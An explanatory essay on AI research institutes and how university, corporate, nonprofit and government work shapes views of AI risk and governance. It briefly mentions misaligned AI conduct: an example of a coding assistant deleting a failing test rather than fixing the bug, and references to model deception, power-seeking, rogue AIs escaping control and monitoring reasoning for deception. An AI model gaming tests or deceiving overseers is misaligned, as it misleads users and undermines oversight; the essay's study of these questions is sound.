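# How university and corporate research institutes shape the understanding of AI risk and the practice of AI governance

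## What kinds of AI research institute are there?

An AI research institute is an organisation whose staff study artificial intelligence and publish what they find. Some institutes mainly try to build better systems. Others study what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how people should control them. Much of what governments, companies and the public believe about the risks of AI comes from a small number of these. Institutes fall into four kinds, according to who employs the researchers: a university, a company that builds AI models, an independent nonprofit or a government.

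Very different organizations are called institutes. The Anthropic Institute is a group of research teams inside a company, while the DeepMind Institute publishes essays. Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute started work inside two existing agencies before the government had decided its legal form. Institutes can be classified more usefully by who pays the staff, who can block a paper's publication, and what access the researchers have to the models they write about.

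### Some basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The model is the trained system, which most people use through a product such as a chatbot. Because capabilities rise quickly, a frontier model can fall well behind within a year.

Researchers can study a model before or after its developer releases it. Pre-deployment research takes place in controlled conditions. Testers might check whether an unreleased model can break into a computer network built for the test. Post-deployment research looks at what happens once people and organisations are using the model. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published one such study in February 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the researchers examined when and why workers let AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) act entirely on their own.

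Alignment is the work of making a model pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Anthropic's Alignment team has the job of keeping future models "helpful, honest, and harmless". A very capable model can still be badly aligned. For example, a coding assistant might delete a failing test when its user wanted the bug fixed.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI systems. Governance covers the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that determine who may build and use AI, and on what terms.

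### The four kinds side by side

Universities run some AI research institutes, including Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford. The Anthropic Institute and the DeepMind Institute belong to companies. Among the independent nonprofits, METR tests frontier models, the Institute for Law & AI does legal research, and the AI Now Institute studies AI's effects on society. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its new German counterpart are government bodies.

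| Kind | Who pays | Who decides what comes out | Compute and model access | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University (Stanford HAI, Berkeley's center, Oxford's initiative) | The university, private donors, foundations, public grants, some companies | Mostly the researchers themselves, with peer review at journals and conferences | Campus computing clusters; released models, plus whatever a developer agrees to share | Academic papers, policy briefs, courses for officials, HAI's yearly AI Index |
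| Corporate (Anthropic Institute, DeepMind Institute) | The parent company | The company, through the managers and editors it employs | Potentially the company's own computers, unreleased models and usage data | Usage reports, tests of model capabilities, essays |
| Independent nonprofit (METR, Institute for Law & AI, AI Now Institute) | Mostly foundations and donors | The institute, within any access agreement it has signed with a developer | Usually little compute; the model access that developers grant | Model evaluations, legal and policy analysis |
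| Government (UK AISI, the German institute) | Taxpayers | The institute and the ministry above it | Public computing; early access to models, largely by agreement with developers | Model evaluations, testing tools, technical standards, advice to ministers |

The four kinds of institute in the table are less distinct in practice. Companies give money to universities, foundations pay for work at both universities and nonprofits, and researchers move between all four.

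### Universities

Stanford enlarged HAI in May 2026 by merging it with Stanford Data Science. The computer scientist James Landay stayed on as director. According to Silicon Valley Daily's *Stanford Merging AI and Data Science Institute* (2026), HAI brought a network of more than 400 scholars, a large industry affiliates programme and a record of $60 million in research grants. Stanford Data Science brought a fellowship programme and a computing cluster called Marlowe, which Stanford University's *Human-Centered AI at Stanford* puts at $30 million.

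Donors paid for much of this, through endowed professorships, fellowships and research grants. The industry ties extend to HAI's advisory council. Its co-chairs are Fei-Fei Li, the institute's founding director, and John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford who chairs the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council doesn't approve papers, so this falls short of corporate control, but it does mean that Stanford HAI isn't fully independent of the companies.

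The Berkeley and Oxford centres have narrower subjects. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 to work on technical alignment, particularly on machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to defer to them. The AI Governance Initiative, part of the Oxford Martin School, combines technical research with policy analysis. Universities can also close such centres, as Oxford did in 2024 with its Future of Humanity Institute, an early centre for research on catastrophic risk.

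Money for AI at American universities is growing fast. In May 2026 Mark Stevens, a venture capitalist on the board of the chip maker Nvidia, and his wife Mary gave $200 million to the University of Southern California (USC). The Los Angeles Times' *A historic $200-million USC gift from Nvidia board member* (2026) described the gift as part of a surge of nine-figure donations, including $100 million for a new AI college at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Most of this money isn't for studying risk. USC, for example, plans to recruit people who will apply AI to medicine, film, business and security.

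Computing power remains scarce even at rich universities. Harvard's Kempner Institute runs what it describes as one of the largest academic AI clusters in the world, and it awards time on the cluster to Harvard faculty whose projects need more computing than they could otherwise get. Harvard University's *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Award recipients* named two winners, one working on software that can prove its own correctness and the other on predicting how viruses evolve. Harvard professors are free to publish whatever they find, but they may have to win a competition to get the computing time for an experiment.

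### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic announced its institute on 11 March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, it began with around 30 people. They came from three existing research teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what Claude can do, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous operation. (A red team attacks its own organization's systems to find weaknesses.) In one project, it had Claude search the Firefox browser's code for security flaws, then tested whether the model could work out how to exploit them by itself. The Societal Impacts team studies how people use Claude, and Economic Research tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads all three teams as Head of Public Benefit.

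In its launch statement, Anthropic said the institute's goal was to tell the world what the company learns as it builds frontier systems and to work with outsiders on the risks. The argument for doing this inside a company is that staff can see information that only the builders of such systems have. Anthropic promised that the institute would report candidly and listen to workers and industries facing displacement. It planned new teams on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. The first outside hires were Matt Botvinick, previously at Google DeepMind, to work on the rule of law; Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia; and Zoë Hitzig, previously at OpenAI, to connect the economic research to the training of models. Because of Hitzig's role, at least some of the institute's work should directly affect the company's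 product.

Two months later Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda with four parts. "Economic diffusion" covers who adopts AI, who gains from it, and how people will become experts if AI takes over the junior jobs that used to train them. "Threats and resilience" covers several questions, including whether AI helps attackers more than defenders in computing and biology. "AI systems in the wild" is about users and institutions, including whether a population that consults the same few models begins to reason and write alike. "AI-driven R&D" covers AI systems that help to build their successors, and how company leaders and governments might rehearse for a sudden acceleration.

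In the agenda, Anthropic also made specific promises to publish more detailed and more frequent figures on AI use and its effects on work, research on where society most needs to strengthen itself against AI-enabled attacks, and more information about how far AI tools have sped up its own research. Outsiders can check whether it publishes these. The general promise of candour is harder to check, because neither the launch statement nor the agenda gives anyone outside the company a say over what the institute holds back.

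The institute and its parent company influence each other. Anthropic expects the institute to influence its decisions, such as how to release new technology, and to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that can appoint members of the company's board. The trust and staff from across the company helped write the institute's agenda. The Societal Impacts team uses its findings "to improve our models and products", according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. The institute's funding also depends on how well the company does. When the institute launched, Anthropic was suing 17 federal agencies and the Executive Office of the President, after the government classified it as a supply chain risk. The Decoder, citing The Verge, reported that Clark had "no concerns" about research funding.

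Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps research of public value in-house because its work on safety and on the inner workings of models has for-profit value as well as public benefit. The same reasoning probably applies to the institute. If so, it is unclear what would happen to a study that would help the public but hurt the business.

Much of the company's safety work happens outside the institute. The merger did not include the Alignment team or the Interpretability team, which studies how models work internally. It also left out Public Policy, which promotes Anthropic's positions on issues such as export controls and model transparency. Research is therefore formally separate from advocacy, though both groups answer to the same company.

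### The DeepMind Institute

On 16 September 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, launched the DeepMind Institute, which focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the launch essay, *Introducing the DeepMind Institute*, Shane Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They concede that present systems still fail at some basic tasks but expect those gaps to close soon. They name cybersecurity and biological threats as current risks and a possible loss of control over self-improving systems as a later one, all of which Constantin (2026) highlights in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

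The three men argue that society needs broad debate before it can reach a consensus on how to handle AGI. They promise to host that debate at the institute, which offers a forum for researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and elsewhere and aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public, as Curi reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (2026). The founders expect that the contributors "will not always agree". The Financial Times reported that the topics would range from science and education to philosophy and human flourishing, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

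In the early essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for keeping a model's written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it for deception, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas evaluate eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption, and Stephen Cave proposes a modest kind of utopianism. Hassabis contributed a scheme for testing frontier models that he had already posted on X. The list has since grown to eight pieces, including the launch essay. One of the additions, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), suggests that AGI may arrive as a society of many cooperating agents rather than a single mind.

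The DeepMind Institute is much closer to a magazine than to a laboratory. Its home page lists essays and their authors but no research teams or data sets, whereas Anthropic moved teams and data into its institute. The page also carries a disclaimer that the essays should not be taken as Google's official view, which gives writers some room to disagree with the company. But Legg, who is managing editor as well as a director, is Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist. Hassabis chairs Google DeepMind and is Alphabet's chief scientist, and Manyika is a president at Google. When one of them publishes a proposal for how governments should test frontier models, few officials will read it as a private citizen's opinion, even though the disclaimer is formally correct.

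### Nonprofits and governments

Independent nonprofits employ their own staff and answer to neither a university nor an AI company, but they still need outside funding. In April 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) publicised $10 million in exploratory grants for the security of emerging technologies, with AI as one of three fields. The recipients included the AI Now Institute and the research organisation RAND, as well as Georgetown University and Stanford's Hoover Institution. Amber Miller, the foundation's president, argues that government and industry cannot close the gap in AI governance alone. Companies have also begun to fund external research. Anthropic is committing $200 million to research on how society can prepare for AI's economic effects (*A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund*, 2026). An economist at a nonprofit or university who accepts such a grant stays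 with her employer but now has a financial tie to an AI developer.

Government institutes are the newest kind. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a comparison by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, who found that these institutes do research, help write standards and connect governments with industry and academia. They have very little regulatory power. Their official status helps them obtain leading models for testing, but they also need good relations with the companies that own the models, and critics fear that this closeness will make them lose their impartiality.

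The recent example is Germany, whose National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Safety and Security Institute, partly on the British model. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes the plan. The institute began as a "virtual" body with its core in two existing agencies, the federal cybersecurity office for security and the Federal Network Agency for safety. This core was reportedly at work by early August, and the formal announcement followed on 31 August. The government wants the institute to evaluate frontier models and advise ministers, and to leave enforcement of the EU's AI Act to others. Interest groups want it clearly separated from both host agencies, which are regulators, because they expect developers to cooperate more readily with a body that cannot punish them. The government has yet to settle how far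 the institute's remit will extend beyond cybersecurity, where it will sit and how freely it can spend. Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of a federally owned limited company.

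## How does corporate research on AI safety differ from university research?

Companies' research on AI safety is mostly about how to train a model to behave well and how to test it before release, while universities write more about ethics and bias. Universities publish more papers, but other researchers cite company papers far more often. Neither group publishes much about what happens once people use AI in hospitals, in banks or at home.

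The main evidence on how corporate and university research differ comes from a count of published papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025, and identifies 1,178 on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). All four researchers belong to the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit. They want companies to open more of their records to outsiders and recommend this in the paper, which is a reason to check their conclusions against their data.

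### How the count works

Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a free database of academic publications. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "foundation model". OpenAlex holds nothing from Anthropic and misses work that companies publish only on their own websites, so the researchers also copied the research listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. They counted research blog posts but left out system cards, which developers publish with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards.

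To find the safety papers, they first searched for any of 23 terms, including "safety", "bias", "risk" and "testing", which roughly halved the set. They then used an OpenAI language model to screen each remaining paper by its title and abstract, and excluded most of them. The resulting definition is broad enough to include a paper on whether a model still answers correctly after small changes to the question, though not everyone would call that safety research.

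Many computer science papers have dozens of authors at several institutions, and crediting the whole paper to each institution would inflate the totals. The researchers therefore divided the credit in proportion to the number of authors at each institution, a method called fractional authorship. If a paper with 100 citations has two authors at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at a university outside the sample, OpenAI receives half a paper and 50 citations, Stanford receives a quarter of a paper and 25 citations, and the remaining quarter is not counted. Author order doesn't affect the credit, so a student who ran every experiment earns her university no more credit than an adviser at a company earns his employer. A person with jobs at both a company and a university is counted under only one of them.

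### Fewer papers, more citations

After this adjustment, the two groups compare as follows.

| | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Citations of those papers | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |
| Papers on safety and reliability | 255 | 438 |

The companies wrote about 30% of the papers (1,527 out of 5,105) and received about 60% of the citations (119,845 out of 198,703). Strauss and colleagues report that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers (although 255 out of 1,527 is closer to 17%) and 12% of the universities'. So the companies that build the models give safety a somewhat larger share of their published research than the universities do. But companies also do research they don't publish, and they have good commercial reasons to keep quiet about how they make models more capable.

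Google DeepMind, which in this count includes the rest of Google, wrote 969 of the 1,527 corporate papers and drew more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. OpenAI published only 64 papers and Anthropic only 62, but OpenAI's averaged 278 citations and Anthropic's 131. Microsoft's 369 papers averaged 32, about the same as the University of Washington's 30, so corporate authorship alone doesn't make a paper widely cited. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the six universities.

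A citation shows that another researcher used a paper, or at least mentioned it, but not that the work made any system safer or that a minister or an engineer read it. Company papers often introduce methods or models that other people build with and cite. Strauss and colleagues point out that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies later refine. Subject matter explains only part of the companies' lead in citations. After the researchers adjusted for topic, a company paper's chance of ranking among the most-cited 1% was still as high as 9%, compared with 2% or less for a university paper.

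One of the most cited papers in the field is missing from these totals. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) had about 13,000 citations, but the dataset includes only an earlier version with none recorded. Including it would raise the companies' share of citations only from 60% to about 63%. Comparisons between single institutions are much less reliable, because that one paper had about as many citations as all 433 papers from the University of Washington combined.

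### Alignment and testing against ethics and bias

The companies' citations in safety research come mainly from two of the study's eight subjects, alignment and testing. Alignment includes work to stop a model from deceiving people or seeking power, but also work to make it helpful. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained further to give answers like the better-rated ones. The missing OpenAI paper is about this technique.

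Ethics and bias account for a much larger share of the influence of university research than of corporate research. Researchers in this area look for errors that vary with a person's race, sex, income or language, for example when a model sorts patients, job applicants or borrowers. Strauss and colleagues say in one place that only academics now pay attention to the subject, and in another, more cautiously, that it is far more prominent in academic work.

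They also argue that companies have changed the meaning of "bias" by treating it as a trait of the model's character. Suppose a model screens job applications. A company researcher might ask what values the model expresses and adjust its training. A statistician would ask whether it rejects more applicants from one group than from another with the same qualifications, and would need the hiring records to find out. A model that expresses good values could still reject equally qualified applicants from one group more often.

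Throughout the period, the companies gave low priority to policy and the effects of products in use, and there was almost no research on the safety of AI agents. Most testing research concerns models before release, so it only partly fills this gap. Strauss and colleagues had two language models review the testing papers and found that only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems in use. The proportion was apparently similar for companies and universities.

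The sorting into subjects also depended on a language model, which had to choose a single subject for each paper. It put several papers on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, under alignment, although the researchers' own definitions place sycophancy among the risks of products in use. The study also names different OpenAI models as the classifier in different places, so another team would struggle to repeat the sorting exactly. These problems are unlikely to reverse a contrast as large as the one in ethics and bias, but they make small differences between subjects hard to trust.

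### Do companies neglect the risks of AI in use?

Strauss and colleagues' most serious charge is that companies "severely neglect" the risks that appear once a product is on the market. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords in eight areas of post-deployment research and found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6% of each group's output, respectively. The table shows how many papers each group published in each area and what share of its generative AI papers they make up, calculated from the totals above.

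| Area | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Accuracy, including false statements | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
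| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

The difference between the companies' 4% and the universities' 6% is too small to support a charge of neglect against companies in particular. If the five companies had matched the universities' share, they would have published about 26 more papers in just over five years. If 4% is severe neglect, 6% seems to be as well.

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole difference. Without them, the share is about 3.5% for the companies and 3.2% for the universities. Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools, which may explain why universities write more about medicine. The companies publish on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, presumably because customers notice when a chatbot makes things up. Both groups have published very little on persuasion and other effects on behaviour, and at about the same rate.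 Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them, although families had already sued the chatbot company Character.ai over harm to teenagers.

Keyword matching makes these figures even less reliable. Any paper with "financial" in its abstract counted as research on finance, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. In medicine the figure was 26%. The search would also miss a paper on lonely people who grow dependent on a chatbot unless its abstract used a word such as "addictive". The true shares could be higher or lower than 4% and 6%, and the errors may differ between the two groups.

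Companies do little research even though they hold the usage data, the records of what people ask their products and how the products respond. This is a better argument against them than the two-point gap. A university researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes people more anxious has to recruit volunteers or work from the few collections of conversations that have become public. The developer already has millions of conversations, so it is more serious when companies do little research than when universities do.

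Even this argument has a limit, because a count of papers doesn't show whether nobody did a study or a company did one without publishing it. The count also leaves out system cards, where developers discuss some of these same risks, including persuasion.

The count also stops in March 2025, before either of the corporate institutes described in the previous section existed. Two of the four parts of the Anthropic Institute's research agenda concern AI in use (economic effects and AI "in the wild"), so the companies' 4% may already be out of date.

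### What earlier counts found

Corporate and university research already differed in subject before ChatGPT was released. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, analysed AI papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020. They used an algorithm to group words that appear in the same abstracts into topics, and measured how evenly research was spread across the topics and how far apart the topics were. They found that the variety of AI research grew quickly after 2012 and stalled from about 2017.

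Company papers covered a narrower range of topics than other papers on every measure, in repeated samples of 1,000 papers each. They concentrated on language, images, recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware for deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that most current AI depends on. Academics wrote relatively more about health, law and ethics. Companies did publish more than their share on one safety topic, adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to fool a model.

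Klinger and colleagues found the same gap in citations. Papers with at least one company author averaged 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for other papers. The medians were one and zero respectively, so a few highly cited papers pulled both averages up. After the researchers adjusted for year, topic and size of the collaboration, company papers still received about twice as many citations.

MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the narrowest institutions in their dataset, alongside Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single institutions are imprecise. These four universities make up most of the academic sample in the later count by Strauss and colleagues. That count therefore compares the companies mostly with the part of academia that most resembles them, and a sample with more ordinary universities would probably show a wider difference.

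Company and university research may be similar partly because the two groups work together. Around 60% of the company papers in the arXiv data had a university co-author, most often from the same elite American institutions. Strauss and colleagues report "surprisingly little" co-authorship in a later sample. They give no figure, so it's unclear whether companies and universities now collaborate less or the studies counted co-authorship differently.

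A third study looked only at companies. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers, from the think tank IAPS, sorted them as follows:

- 31 papers were about improving human feedback in training.
- 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people can understand.
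- 10 were about robustness, or how well a model holds up under unusual or hostile inputs.
- 9 were about testing models for dangerous abilities or tendencies.
- 11 covered everything else, including three on whether models seek power and one on "model organisms", small models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem.

The search found no papers on the safety of many AI systems interacting, or on control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is badly aligned. The first gap is partly due to the search method. DeepMind had published relevant work on groups of agents, but the search found only papers with particular words in their titles or links on company websites.

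This count is probably incomplete. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a web summary of the study, gives a total of 61 papers, apparently from before the researchers found a fault in their code that had excluded relevant work. In *IAPS*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, Stein-Perlman (2024) called paper counts crude because they don't measure the papers' quality. In the comments, Arthur Conmy, apparently writing as a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, estimated that the dataset lacked about half of the company's interpretability work. Delaney accepted that the search had this limitation but declined to add the missing papers, since correcting only one company's list would make the comparison inconsistent. That was reasonable, but it means the percentages show only roughly where the companies concentrated their research and can't be used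 to rank them.

### Why the two kinds of research differ

Computing power is the most obvious explanation. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* that companies had more than 1,000 times as much of it as universities. In the same week of 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available for AI, and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. An academic with any access to such chips typically had between one and eight. These figures are from December 2024, so the ratio may no longer hold. They also come from Stanford HAI, which was arguing for public funding for universities, although both purchases were announced publicly and can be checked.

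Universities don't have enough chips to train frontier models, so companies lead in research on how to train them. The companies' large salaries also draw away the people who could do this work at universities. But computing power doesn't explain every difference between corporate and university research. Interpretability was the companies' second-largest subject, although Delaney and colleagues note that it doesn't require the largest models and may suit academics particularly well. A study of how people respond to a chatbot doesn't need thousands of chips either.

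For that kind of study, access is the bigger obstacle. Companies can see user conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used in a model's later training and the results of internal tests. Most outsiders see only the finished product. This largely explains why universities publish so little on AI in use, and Strauss and colleagues want companies to be legally required to share some of these records. Companies also publish little on AI in use, which lack of access can't explain.

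The companies studied by Delaney and colleagues published 31 papers on human feedback and one on model organisms, which are models deliberately given dangerous traits so that researchers can study them. Commercial incentives might explain the difference. Delaney and colleagues asked whether research on each subject would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback does all three, because chatbots trained this way offend fewer people, are less likely to produce illegal content and are much better at doing what users ask. Research on model organisms does badly on these criteria. It could alarm the public and encourage new regulation, and a company that had demonstrated a danger in its own laboratory might find it harder to deny negligence after an accident.

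Corporate incentives explain less about interpretability research, which does little for a company's reputation with customers and has indirect commercial value. Anthropic wrote most of the papers on it, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's particular values and history. The same three people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so hindsight may explain some of the agreement between the two.

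Strauss and colleagues add a more contested explanation. They argue that alignment and testing grew out of a philosophy of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control over our future. In their account, this philosophy treats the model as the source of danger and puts unlikely future catastrophes ahead of present harms. They say it spread among the companies and then into universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Stanford HAI.

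This claim has some truth to it. Reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding all three companies in the IAPS study, and the Berkeley center has worked on alignment from the start. But Strauss and colleagues did not measure anyone's motives, and they cite only a few sources for the claim. Stanford HAI is an odd example because its scholars study such a wide range of topics. Many people who worry about losing control of AI disagree with researchers who put present harms first, and would also reject the word "unlikely".

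If fear of catastrophe had set the companies' agenda, they should have published many papers on power-seeking, model organisms and control, the subjects closest to that fear. Only four of their 80 papers were on these subjects. Nearly eight times as many were on human feedback, where the same experiments could address a worry about the future and improve a product. This comparison is rough, because interpretability might one day expose a deceptive model, and some of the work on human feedback is about supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Existential-risk thinking probably helped to put alignment on the companies' agenda, but commercial usefulness still seems to better explain which parts of it they pursued.

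## Who defines the risks of AI, and why do their lists differ?

Universities, companies and nonprofits all publish lists of the risks of AI. The lists differ mainly because some cover harms to people, some cover the causes of a disaster, and companies' lists cover dangerous abilities of their own models. Other people then use these lists to decide what to study, fund or regulate.

### How a list affects what people measure

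The largest public list is the MIT AI Risk Repository. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts this database into 24 kinds of risk. In late 2025, some of the same researchers asked 272 experts to rate the 24 kinds of risk between them. Each expert estimated how likely the risks in their field were to cause harm at each of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

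One of the 24 risks is AI welfare, the possibility that people might mistreat AI systems capable of suffering. The survey's scale covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy, but none covered harm to an AI system. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that they told the experts to adapt the column on human rights. The experts found this difficult, and the researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts. Expert ratings of a listed risk can therefore be hard to interpret if nobody has defined what the harm would look like.

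Measurement in turn affects funding. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact and to divide their effort accordingly. A risk without a clear estimate is hard to rank, so organisations are less likely to budget for it.

Laws and other governance documents cover the risks on the MIT list unevenly. Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used a language model to compare more than 1,000 governance documents with the list, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). The repository's *AI Governance Map* shows that the documents most often cover security flaws, reliability, privacy and transparency, and seldom cover AI welfare, dangers from many AI systems interacting, or the concentration of power. Most of the documents come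 from the US federal government, according to the repository, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

AI welfare and interacting systems are also rare in the lists that researchers publish, which may be one reason why lawmakers ignore them. But this doesn't explain why lawmakers neglect concentrated power. The experts in the survey ranked it among the five most severe risks, and more than three-quarters of the published lists cover the wider category of social, economic and environmental harm that includes it.

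### Four lists and one scam

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot to write persuasive messages that appear to come from the victim's bank. Four well-known lists, including the MIT repository, treat this case very differently. Google DeepMind's *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Kasirzadeh and colleagues, 2022) divides the harms of language models into 21 risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, sets out four sources of catastrophic risk. The fourth list is the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an example of a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which abilities of a model call for which safeguards.

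| List | What one entry is | Main categories | Where the scam goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | A risk named in an earlier document | Seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains | "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", under malicious actors and misuse |
| Google DeepMind's taxonomy | A harm that a language model could cause or assist | Discrimination and hate speech; information hazards; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; environmental and socioeconomic harms | Malicious uses |
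| Center for AI Safety's overview | A source of catastrophe | Malicious use; AI race; organisational risks; rogue AIs | Closest to malicious use, but too small to count as a catastrophe |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | An ability of a model that could lead to severe harm | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | No category |

The MIT AI Risk Repository compiles risks from other lists. Slattery and colleagues searched for documents that classify the risks of AI in general, and left out any that dealt with a single risk or industry. They found 17,288 records. Software that learns from reviewers' choices ranked these by likely relevance, and the reviewers stopped after 7,945, when relevant records no longer appeared. This produced 43 documents, and experts' suggestions have since brought the total to 74. Version 4 added the most recent nine documents and about 200 entries,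 according to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

The database now has 1,725 entries, but many describe the same risks in different words. The average document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains. AI welfare appears in 3% of the documents and risks from interacting AI systems in 7%. These figures show what people write about, but the database doesn't record how likely or serious each risk is.

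A second scheme sorts the entries by cause, based on whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and whether it came before or after the system's release. The scam counts as caused by a human, intentional and after release. If the fraudster used the same message to steal a hospital employee's password and shut down the hospital's computers, the case would probably move to the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons, because the researchers put each risk only in its most relevant category. A single reviewer sorted each entry, and nobody outside the team has yet tested whether other people would sort them the same way.

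An earlier version of DeepMind's taxonomy, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), listed help with fraud and scams as a malicious use, along with cheaper disinformation, code for cyberattacks and illegitimate surveillance. Scams fit easily because the taxonomy starts from the ways a language model's text can hurt someone and doesn't require the harm to be large.

DeepMind's taxonomy also shaped the MIT list, because Slattery and colleagues started from its six areas and added categories for risks that didn't fit. The main additions were failures of AI systems themselves (including systems that pursue their own goals), security flaws, competition between developers and failures of governance. The researchers acknowledge that any starting framework gives them a particular "lens". The MIT list, which other people now use as a neutral reference, is therefore a heavily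 changed version of a company's list.

The Center for AI Safety's overview, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, groups catastrophic AI risks by cause: malicious use, races between companies or countries, accidents in careless organisations, and AI systems that escape control. It discusses persuasive AI under malicious use, but focuses on propaganda that could mislead whole societies and leaves out smaller harms, such as the theft of one person's pension.

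OpenAI's framework defines risks by what a model can do, and tracks an ability only if the harm it could lead to meets several conditions. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people can already do, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Fraud fits the last two conditions poorly, because it is old and banks can sometimes recover the money. The first version of the framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, but OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 and said it would handle that risk through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. Those rules still prohibit fraud, but the framework doesn't require anyone to measure how much a new model would help a scammer.

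Fraud can look catastrophic when the losses from all scams are added up. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. The experts gave each of the 24 risks, including fraud, at least a 5% chance of causing one by 2030, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. By that standard, a list limited to single disasters could omit a large harm made up of millions of small ones.

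### Four meanings of "AI safety"

The name of the field causes similar confusion. The economist Scott Wallsten is president of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, finds at least four meanings of "AI safety":

- technical research on alignment;
- tests of frontier models for dangerous capabilities, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave;
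- engineering to make systems in use robust and reliable;
- the design of institutions to govern the development of frontier AI.

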